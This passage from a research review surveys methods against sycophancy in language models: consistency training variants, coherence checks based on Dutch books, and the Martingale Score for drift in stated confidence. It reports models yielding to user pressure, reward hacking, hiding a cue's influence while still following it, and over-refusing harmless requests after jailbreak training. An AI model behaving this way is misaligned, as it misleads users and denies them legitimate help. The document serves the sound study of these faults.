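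Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the numbers that the model computes internally for each token, called activations. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, defined its loss as the average squared distance

$$\left\| h_{t,l}(\text{prompt with cue}) - h^{\text{original}}_{t,l}(\text{clean prompt}) \right\|^2$$

over every layer *l* of the network and every token *t* that follows the cue. Here *h* stands for the activations, and "original" means the model before training. The researchers first checked the idea by copying activations from clean prompts into the same model's run on the prompts with cues. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. ACT trains the model to produce those activations by itself, which got Gemma 2 2B only to 64%.

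*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes attention consistency training (AttCT), which trains a model to distribute its attention the same way with and without a cue. As the model processes a token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far, which determines how much it draws on each. A cue can pull some of that weight away from the question. AttCT compares the weights with and without the cue using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of weights are identical and largest when they don't overlap. The loss averages this divergence over heads, tokens and layers.

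Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) ignores the model's internal workings and wording, and matches only how often it gives the suggested answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, had the model answer each version of a question 128 times. Each response to the version with the cue then earns the reward

$$-(p_{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{clean}})(T - p_{\text{cue}})$$

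where the two *p*'s are the rates of giving the suggested answer, and *T* is 1 if this response gives it and 0 if not. If the model gives the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a response that follows the suggestion earns −0.21 and any other response earns +0.14. Once the rates are equal, every reward is zero.

Imran and colleagues designed RMCT to avoid a side effect of BCT. BCT trains a model on its responses to clean prompts. These responses never mention the cue, so the model may learn to stop mentioning the cue without learning to ignore it. This matters because a user who reads "since you suggested B" can discount the answer. They tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and looked at the responses in which a cue had still changed the answer. After BCT, fewer of those responses mentioned the cue. RMCT mostly avoided this, although gpt-oss-20b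 less often mentioned the cue used in its training. RMCT takes more computing time. Training on 64 questions took more than 16,000 responses, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to have a significant effect but only one response for each.

### Results on wrong suggestions

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They measured how often each model avoided that answer:

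| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 80% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% |

No model could be expected to reach 100%, because models sometimes choose the suggested option by mistake without influence from the user. Neither method changed accuracy on the original questions by more than 2.5 points. But the target responses had to come from the model itself. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 reduced Gemini's accuracy from 90% to 66%.

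The same study shows that a model can learn to ignore too much. Irpan and colleagues used BCT against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model won't refuse it. On one benchmark, the attacks' success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 68% to 3%. But on a set of harmless requests that looked suspicious, the share the model answered also fell, from 98% to 73%.

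BCT trains on responses that the model wrote before training began, which may encourage it to memorize the wording of the examples. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model write new responses throughout training. The student, which is the model in training, answers the prompt with the cue. A frozen copy of the original model sees only the clean prompt and scores each token the student wrote. The penalty for a token is

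$$\log P_{\text{student}}(\text{token} \mid \text{cue}) - \log P_{\text{frozen}}(\text{token} \mid \text{clean})$$

If the student gives the answer C a probability of 60% and the frozen copy gives it 10%, the penalty is 1.79, and training makes C less likely. Three models chose the user's wrong answer on an average of 15.4% of questions before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after the on-policy version. BCT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of their original values.

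Most of these tests put the suggestion and the question in a single message. The few results from longer conversations are less reassuring. Imran and colleagues tested only one cue that spanned several turns, a conversation that already contained a wrong answer, and BCT made gpt-oss-20b more likely to follow it. Gautam and colleagues had a user neutrally reject Gemma 3 27B's answers for up to 20 turns and measured how frustrated its replies sounded. BCT nearly eliminated the frustrated tone, but ACT and AttCT made it stronger than before training. The test didn't measure accuracy, but repeated rejection is a common form of pressure.

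### Correct suggestions lose influence too

In these tests, as in PARROT, every suggestion was wrong, so a model could do well by ignoring them all. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran the test that earlier work on these methods had left out. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B with all four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's suggestion. They recorded their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored were right.

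To compare right and wrong suggestions fairly, they took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training when there was no cue. They then suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one, and counted how often the model gave the answer suggested:

| Model and method | Correct suggestion, before → after | Wrong suggestion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
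| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones in every row. This also happens in larger models. Gupta and colleagues cite Tang and Khanna, who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on a target equivalent to BCT's and found that the models agreed less often with users who were right.

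The training objective explains the result. BCT's loss is the logarithmic scoring rule, but it scores the model against the answer it gave before developers added the suggestion, not against the correct answer. A proper scoring rule rewards the best prediction of the outcome, and the suggestion can't help predict an answer the model has already given, so the loss is lowest when the suggestion has no effect. The ACT and AttCT losses reach zero when the suggestion changes nothing inside the model, and RMCT stops changing the model when the two rates are equal. None of the four objectives depends on whether the suggestion is true.

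The training data included 239 questions where the suggested answer was correct. On 144 of them, Gemma's answer without the cue differed from the suggestion, so BCT trained it to reject a correct answer. For Llama, there were 114 such questions.

Ignoring the suggestions was close to the right policy for this data. They were correct about 20% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance on a question with four options. By the formula for four-option hints, a suggestion from such a source should lower the log-odds of the option it names by about 0.3. The danger is that a model trained this way will also ignore users whose suggestions are right far more often.

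Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by changing its targets. In one version, they used Bayes' rule to update the model's original answer probabilities as if the suggestion were right 80% of the time, then sampled the target from the updated probabilities. In another, the target was the model's original answer if that was correct, or the suggestion if only that was correct, and they dropped questions where both were wrong. Both versions preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions, but also more of the influence of wrong ones.

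The Bayesian version's failure is unsurprising, because its targets give every suggestion the same weight. A perfect Bayesian would do the same if nothing in the prompt distinguished reliable users from unreliable ones, and could then favour correct suggestions only by using what it already knew about the question. The models in this study also had to answer with a single letter, which left them no room to check a suggestion first.

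The effect of training also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the model answered correctly without a cue, and measured how much training reduced the rate at which a wrong suggestion changed the answer:

| Model and method | Suggestion before the question | Just after the answer options | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 40% | 18% |
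| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 75% | 62% |

The negative figures mean that Llama followed late suggestions more often after BCT than before. The last two figures for Gemma with RMCT are too high because that model had developed a strong preference for the answer D, so it seemed to resist suggestions of any other letter. A stricter count reduces them to 18% and 10%. Only RMCT on Llama kept most of its effect.

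In a conversation, an objection comes after the question and the model's answer, so later positions matter most for the importer's chatbot. Developers can address part of this by varying where suggestions appear in the training data. When Gupta and colleagues spread them over four positions, BCT also worked at the end of the prompt in both models. On Llama, though, its effect on suggestions at the front fell by half, and correct suggestions still lost their influence.

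Training seems to weaken the model's response to suggestions without removing the mechanism that produces it. A few attention heads carry most of a suggestion's influence to the answer. Replacing those heads' activations with their values from the same prompt without the suggestion corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused after training.

### When the model's own answer is the problem

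Consistency training relies on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT.

To produce sycophancy, they fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The user was always right in training, but the models learned to confirm wrong answers too. In a clean prompt, the user asked only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. In the version with the cue, the user suggested 14 and asked whether that was correct.

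ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average, though the direction varied more between runs. Both methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by 55 points for ACT and 49 for BCT.

Africa and Mani attribute the increase to the models they started with, which were already systematically sycophantic. These models often gave sycophantic responses even to clean prompts, and training taught them to repeat the sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues had started from ordinary assistants, whose responses to clean prompts were usually sound. Sycophancy and reward hacking may have responded differently to training because sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Training for consistency would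 then reinforce sycophancy but disrupt reward hacking.

Consistency training seems less risky for finished assistants. It raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy before consistency training and to test for it again afterwards.

### Removing the pressure but keeping the evidence

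Suppose the importer forwards the notice of a port strike and adds, "You're obviously wrong, fix it." The clean prompt should leave out only the angry sentence. If it leaves out the whole message, consistency training will teach the model to keep its forecast at 80%, although the notice should lower it to 67%. The model's forecast with only the angry sentence removed is a counterfactual reference, like those that Mohsin and colleagues used to score responses during training.

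Yang and Yeung used them in July 2026 to correct a model while it runs, a method they call a report-coordinate clamp. The model first processes the prompt without the pressure, and a program records some of its activations just before it answers. The model then processes the full prompt, and the program replaces the corresponding activations with the recorded ones.

To find out which activations to replace, they copied activations between runs that had ended in opposite answers. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, the copying switched the model to the other run's answer 95% of the time. Copying from a run with the same answer changed the result only 3% of the time. They therefore clamped layers 24 to 27 and compared this with other methods on their witness benchmark:

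| Method | Resistance | Responsiveness | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.88 | 300 |
| Steering activations in one fixed direction | 0.53 | 0.57 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning only to resist | 1.00 | 0.01 | 125 |
| Clamp with two passes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 300 |
| Clamp compiled into one pass | 0.73 | 0.97 | 50 |

Fixed steering pushes the model equally hard whether a user is insisting or offering evidence. The model fine-tuned only to resist pressure, described in the previous section, hardly ever updated. The clamp avoids both problems because the reference already reflects the evidence.

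The perfect scores are unsurprising because the program copies in activations from a run in which nobody applied pressure. Yang and Yeung describe the result as an upper bound. An operator who can write the edited prompt could just show the user the model's answer to it. The one-pass clamp, a small trained component that works from the real prompt alone, is more practical. It failed to block the pressure in about a quarter of cases, but that figure is imprecise because it comes from only 50 episodes.

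The two-pass clamp also helped on ordinary multiple-choice questions. In one test, a model that had answered wrongly received a reliable correction while the user insisted on a different wrong answer. The clamp raised the rate at which models adopted the correction from 62% to 84% in Qwen, from 57% to 68% in Mistral 7B and from 73% to 87% in Llama. The edited prompt was easy to write because the user's wrong claim was a separate piece of text.

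Real messages are often harder to edit. If the importer writes "I've shipped through this port for ten years and you're wrong", the sentence expresses both displeasure and relevant experience, so deleting it to remove the pressure also removes evidence. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that the clamp will correct too much or too little in such cases. An editor could rewrite the sentence as "Someone with ten years' experience at this port disagrees", which is calmer and keeps the information. But someone still has to judge whether a bare "I don't think that's right" is evidence, and the clamp needs that judgement as an input.

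The July results also don't independently confirm the September paper in which Yang and Yeung trained a model to act on a source's stated reliability, because both papers use the same benchmark and mainly the same model. The authors report the loss of responsiveness after resist-only training in a companion paper too, and they give a similar warning about that result.

### From answers to probabilities

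Almost all of these results concern which answer a model chooses. Irpan, Han, Gupta and their colleagues counted multiple-choice answers, and Africa and Mani counted responses that showed a fault. RMCT comes closer to probabilities because it matches how often a model gives an answer over many attempts, but that rate isn't the probability the model would state if a user asked. Nearly all of these tests, like SWAY, would miss a drop in stated confidence if the answer stayed the same.

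Yang and Yeung looked for activations that control stated confidence, with little success. Clamping the activations they had identified for the answer moved the answer by 0.63 on their measure, while clamping those for confidence moved the stated confidence by only 0.05. The perfect scores for resistance and responsiveness therefore apply only to answers, and the method has not yet been shown to keep a stated probability steady under pressure.

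Developers could extend the training methods to stated probabilities fairly easily. BCT trains the model to copy its whole response to the clean prompt, so if that response ends with "Confidence: 80%", the number becomes part of the target. However, BCT's loss depends only on the probability of writing "80", so it treats "79" as no better than "20". The squared error that ConfTuner uses would penalize "79" less. Imran and colleagues note that rate matching can be extended to properties with more than two values, so developers could use it to match the distributions of stated probabilities with and without pressure.

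Even perfect consistency would leave a model only as well calibrated as it was on the clean prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B in Zhang and colleagues' tests, it could at best undo the rise in calibration error after a persuasive message, leaving the first-turn error of 22 points. To do better, developers would first have to improve the probabilities the model initially states, for instance by training it with a proper scoring rule, and then train it to keep them when a user applies pressure without giving evidence.

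## Checking whether related probabilities fit together

Consistency training compares a model's answers to the same question asked in two ways. A developer can also check whether its answers to different questions are coherent, meaning that together they obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives a shipment a 70% chance of clearing customs by Friday and, in another session, a 50% chance of not clearing by then. The two numbers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%, so the developer can tell before Friday that at least one is wrong.

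### Bets that win whatever happens

The usual way to measure incoherence is to treat each probability as a price at which the model must buy or sell a bet. If the model gives a 70% chance that the shipment clears customs, a ticket that pays 1 euro if it clears costs 70 cents. If the model also gives a 50% chance that the shipment doesn't clear, the opposite ticket costs 50 cents. A bettor could then sell the model both tickets for 1.20 euros. Exactly one will pay out, so the bettor pays 1 euro and keeps 20 cents whether or not the shipment clears. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

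Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that, for any finite set of events, the stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. If the probabilities are coherent, every bet at those prices has an expected profit of zero, so no combination of bets can win in every outcome. If they are incoherent, a Dutch book always exists, so a search for Dutch books can detect any incoherence. As Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, a model that passes this test can't fail any other test of coherence on the same answers.

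*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a model forecasting a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but it gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. At these probabilities, a bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, one of the narrow tickets pays exactly what the bettor owes, and if it falls outside, nobody owes anything. Either way the bettor keeps 0.011, which is the profit per unit staked because the three stakes add up to 1.

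With more events, a computer can find the best set of bets. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event *i*, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor stakes $b_i$ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The arbitrage profit is then

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i (M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The minimum is the bettor's worst result across all outcomes, and the maximum is taken over the stakes to make that worst result as good as possible. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, but the list of outcomes can become very long. With four possible ranges a day, there are 4 outcomes for one day and 256 for four days. Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking full coherence is NP-complete for arbitrary sets of logically related claims, which means that no efficient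 general method is known. Practical tests therefore use small groups of questions.

The arbitrage profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one probability. In the stock example, the gap of 0.0334 closes if the probabilities of both narrow ranges rise by a third of that, 0.011, and the probability of the wide range falls by the same amount. If a coherent forecast lies within 0.011 of every stated probability, no bet can have an expected profit of more than 0.011 per unit staked under that forecast, so no bettor can guarantee more. The minimax theorem shows that a bettor can always guarantee a profit equal to the smallest adjustment.

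### Fifteen models and a gut feeling

Andrews and Sarkar applied this measure to 15 models, using 100 pairs of a stock and a date. Each model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns but not its name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them, each in a separate session.

The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models were usually also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which would affect their accuracy scores. The correlation also doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate.

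Even GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was well above what rounding could produce, and randomness explains little of it, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repeats. Asking all 14 questions at once had a larger effect and almost eliminated the incoherence. This doesn't show that the model's separate answers had become reliable, because, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) explains, a model that sees all the alternatives together can make its numbers add up by simple arithmetic. A coherence test therefore needs a separate session for each question.

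The experiment closest to conversational pressure added a short note from the user to each question. There were seven notes, and Andrews and Sarkar tested them only on GPT-OSS-120B:

- "I had coffee this morning, by the way."
- "I've got about 10% of my savings invested in this company, by the way."
- "I'm honestly pretty scared about what this stock might do next."
- A remark that the user loved gambling and taking big risks.
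- "I'm feeling really optimistic about this."
- "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way."
- A remark that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

At least six of the notes significantly increased incoherence, including the one about coffee. The notes about a gut feeling and optimism had the largest effects, and irrelevant details could make the model about ten times as incoherent.

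The gut feeling could do this because the note accompanied every question, so the user was in effect claiming 70% for both an event and its opposite. Suppose the model would otherwise give these 30% and 70%, and it moves each answer halfway toward the user's number. It then states 50% and 70%, which add up to 120%. An increase in arbitrage profit means that the note affected the answers in ways that don't fit together, but it doesn't show how far each probability moved.

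A coherence test also works before anyone knows the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar asked about single-day returns two, five and ten years in the future, and found average arbitrage profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

### Does correcting the forecasts make them more accurate?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had already tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for incoherence. They used ten separate checks instead of searching for every possible Dutch book. They took some questions from prediction websites and generated others from news articles, then wrote logically related versions of each.

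Their arbitrage metric assumes a different kind of betting, in which moving a price from *p* to *p′* earns the bettor ln(*p′*/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p′*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. If a model gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

The metric is 0.010 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which Paleka and colleagues set as the threshold for failing a check. It is 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, although both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.10. The metric is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability can be a large change in the odds. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs.

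The table shows six of the ten checks and how strongly violations of each check correlated with the models' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more incoherent models tended to make worse forecasts.

| Check | Rule | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
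| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check correlated most strongly with accuracy. Negation, the simplest check, gave opposite results on the two sets of questions. The sample of forecasters was small, and part of the correlation probably reflects general ability, since error rates on a test of college-level knowledge also correlated with the same Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38).

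Paleka and colleagues then tried correcting the forecasts. They asked GPT-4o mini a question and some related ones, calculated the coherent prices that would earn a bettor the most against its answers, and used those prices as the new forecasts. This made the forecasts more coherent on the checks used for the correction, but it didn't reliably improve their coherence on other checks or their accuracy.

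That result seems to conflict with a theorem, but the theorem covers only the average score across the related questions. Under the theorem, replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones (those with the smallest total squared change) improves the average Brier score in every possible outcome. Dragonevskiy extends this to partial sets of checks. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't, the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. The average Brier score improves from 0.17 to 0.16 if the event happens and from 0.37 to 0.36 if it doesn't. But if the event happens, the score on the original question worsens from 0.09 to 0.16, so a user who asked only that question is worse off.

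More recently, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved both coherence and accuracy in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* by using a model's reasoning as well as its numbers. For each question, one model wrote the opposite question, a set of alternatives that covered all the possibilities, and a series of progressively broader events. A version of GPT-5.1 with access to news search then made a separate forecast for each. Finally, a smaller model trained for the purpose read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revised the forecasts together.

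On questions released after training, this lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and the measures of incoherence by 82% to 90%. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent ones removed all of the measured incoherence but lowered the Brier score by only 2.8%. The trained model lowered it by a similar 2.7% when it had no access to the reasoning. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from working out which of two conflicting forecasts had the better argument, which a model can't do from the numbers alone.

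### A check for manipulation

Incoherence can also show that a user has shifted a model's probability. Suppose a model gives claim A a probability of 50%, then raises it to 70% because a user who wants A to be true keeps insisting without giving a reason. In a fresh session, a tester asks for the probability that A is false, and the model gives 50%. The two probabilities add up to 120%, so the Dutch book from the customs example works here too.

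This check is valid only if the user's message contains no evidence. If the user had forwarded a document that justified 70%, both answers would be right given the information in their own sessions. A bettor could still profit from the difference, but only because one session lacked the document. Imel and Qi (2026) also point out in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* that the laws of probability don't by themselves require answers from separate sessions to agree.

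The tester could instead include the user's message in both sessions, as Andrews and Sarkar did with their notes. Whatever the message is worth as evidence, the two answers should then take it into account and still add up to 1. But this version misses a model that gives the user exactly what they want, raising A to 70% and lowering its opposite to 30%. Here is how the two versions would treat five invented models:

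| What the model does | P(A) with message | P(not A) with message | P(not A) in fresh session | Sum, message in both | Sum, message in one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pressure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Moves only A to please the user | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Moves both to please the user | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Updates correctly on real evidence | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
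| Is always certain of A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The third and fourth models give identical answers, although one responded to pressure and the other to evidence. A test of the probabilities alone cannot distinguish them, so the tester has to judge whether the message was evidence.

The last model passes both versions however wrong it is. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but perfectly coherent. Qwen2.5-7B comes close to this. Dragonevskiy found that it had almost no incoherence on a combined set of simple checks but was almost completely certain on most of the questions. A low incoherence score can therefore mean that a model rarely expresses doubt.

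A tester also needs to know how the model behaves without any pressure. Imel and Qi had small models act as members of a simulated social network. Each model saw a claim, its own earlier probability and its neighbours' probabilities. The researchers then replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability *p* with 1 − *p*. A model's two answers should have added up to 1, but the sum averaged 1.18 for Qwen3-4B. If a tester measured a sum of 1.2 for such a model after a user had insisted, most of the excess over 1 might have been there before the user did so.

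Asking for the probability of A itself in the fresh session would avoid this problem and measure the user's influence more directly. Consistency training relies on this comparison between answers about A in the two sessions. The opposite question also tests for a different fault, a tendency to favour whatever claim the prompt states. A model with that fault could give A the same high probability in every session and appear stable.

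Imel and Qi also tried a simple repair, averaging the answer to each question with 1 minus the answer to its opposite. In the manipulation example, this gives 60% for A and 40% for its opposite, which removes the Dutch book but leaves half of the user's influence.

### Coherence as a training reward

Coherence is attractive as a training reward because no one has to know the right answers. Andrews proposes generating groups of related questions, asking a model for probabilities, and using the arbitrage profit as a penalty. The questions should come in several wordings, and a second model could look for groups on which the first is likely to fail. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly for rewarding models based on how their answers relate to each other. They classify sycophancy as a failure of consistency between answers, because the answer changes with the user's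 preference even though the question hasn't.

Both papers are proposals without experiments, and both warn against using coherence alone. Pres and colleagues note that a model might avoid contradicting itself by becoming unhelpfully cautious. They suggest adding a weighted penalty for inconsistency to an ordinary training objective.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee coherence. Dragonevskiy illustrates why with a collection of text by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and another who always denies it. Suppose the first wrote 75% of the formal passages and 25% of the informal ones. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 75% in a formal context and 25% in an informal one, although the style has no bearing on whether the claim is true. More data can't correct this, because the predictions already match the text perfectly. Similarly, if people in the training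 text usually give way to someone who insists, a good predictor will learn to give way too.

Training for better calibration or forecasting doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that models stated lower confidence on logically easier questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of improving calibration left these violations unchanged. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 54,000 forecasting questions with rewards based on accuracy and the Brier score. The trained model did 15% better on the overall arbitrage metric from Paleka and colleagues' checks, but 46% worse on the negation check.

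Dragonevskiy trained directly against Dutch books, penalizing a model when its probabilities for a claim and its opposite didn't add up to 1, or when it answered the same claim differently in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format. In the first experiment, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, two of the four runs became more coherent by no longer distinguishing true claims from false ones. Dragonevskiy found that the model in these runs either gave every claim 50% or gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts.

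The second experiment added a Brier score on claims with known answers, and eight of ten runs met the standard for avoiding collapse. The typical profit from negation bets was 0.0015, compared with 0.28 after training on the facts alone. The average profit from differences between formats fell from 0.12 to 0.04, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83%. Adding the Brier score without the coherence penalty did not reduce the differences between formats, so that improvement came from the penalty. Results were less stable with a 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs collapsed despite the Brier score.

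None of these experiments included a user who wanted a particular answer. A developer could replace one of the two formats with a conversation in which a user insists on A, but the penalty wouldn't determine which answer should change. If the model gives A 70% under pressure and gives its opposite 50% in a fresh session, lowering either number reduces the penalty equally. Training might settle on 60% and 40%, which would move the fresh answer toward what the user wanted.

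The developer could prevent this by holding the fresh answer fixed and training only the answer given under pressure. But that is consistency training with the question reversed, and it would also teach the model to ignore users who are right.

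## Checking how a probability moves from turn to turn

A Dutch book exploits probabilities that conflict at the same time. A trader can also profit from a single probability that changes predictably during a conversation. Suppose a model gives a shipment an 80% chance of clearing customs by Friday, but always drops to 60% when someone asks "Are you sure?" The trader sells the model a ticket that pays 1 euro if the shipment clears by Friday, and charges 80 cents for it. The trader then asks the question, buys the ticket back for 60 cents and keeps 20 cents, whether or not the shipment clears in time.

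A rational forecaster can't lose money this way because its expected future probability equals its present one, which is called the martingale property. If it expected to say 60% in a minute, it would already say 60%.

The property still allows large changes, including after an objection. With the somewhat informed users described earlier, an objection should lower the model's probability from 80% to 57%, and silence should raise it to 89%. These users object to 28% of its answers, so the average is still 0.28 × 0.57 + 0.72 × 0.89, or 80%. The trader's question, unlike these objections, gives no evidence about the shipment because the trader always asks it.

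### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for predictable changes with a regression. They collect many pairs of earlier and later probabilities and fit a line that predicts the change, Δ*b*, from the earlier probability, *b*:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \text{error}$$

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, and it should be zero for a rational forecaster. If the slope is 0.1 and β₀ is −0.05, a probability of 80% rises to 83% on average and one of 20% falls to 17%. He et al. call this entrenchment, because the model moves further in the direction it already favoured. If the signs are reversed, 80% falls to 77% and 20% rises to 23%. A negative slope suggests that the model gives too much weight to new information and too little to what it knew before.

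The models tested were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models. They forecast events from prediction websites, judged contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. Some prompts included an instruction to think critically, some included an instruction to favour the initial view, and some included neither. GPT-4o estimated the probability expressed at each step of the models' reasoning. The models didn't state probabilities themselves.

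When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. These averages are per step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

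In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero were less accurate. For models reasoning alone, a score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which a forecaster gets by always saying 50%, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse. This is a correlation between setups, so it doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors. He et al. did not establish the same link for paper decisions, and they attribute this to noise in the decisions.

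No user took part in these experiments, though He and colleagues suggest using the score to study sycophancy. For that purpose, a tester would also have to check the average change. If a model lowered its probability by 20 points on every question after "Are you sure?", the regression would put the whole drop into β₀ and leave the slope at zero, even though the trader would still make 20 cents each time.

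Several studies have measured that average. Tran's Qwen2.5-7B lost confidence even when the user agreed with it. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 points on average over five turns. Most of the fall came from open-ended questions, where it dropped from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by less than a point. On factual and technical questions, all three models were almost certain throughout, which left little room for an increase. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) found that stated confidence sometimes rose after a hint that contained no information, apparently because the conversation had gone on longer.

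### Comparing movement with uncertainty

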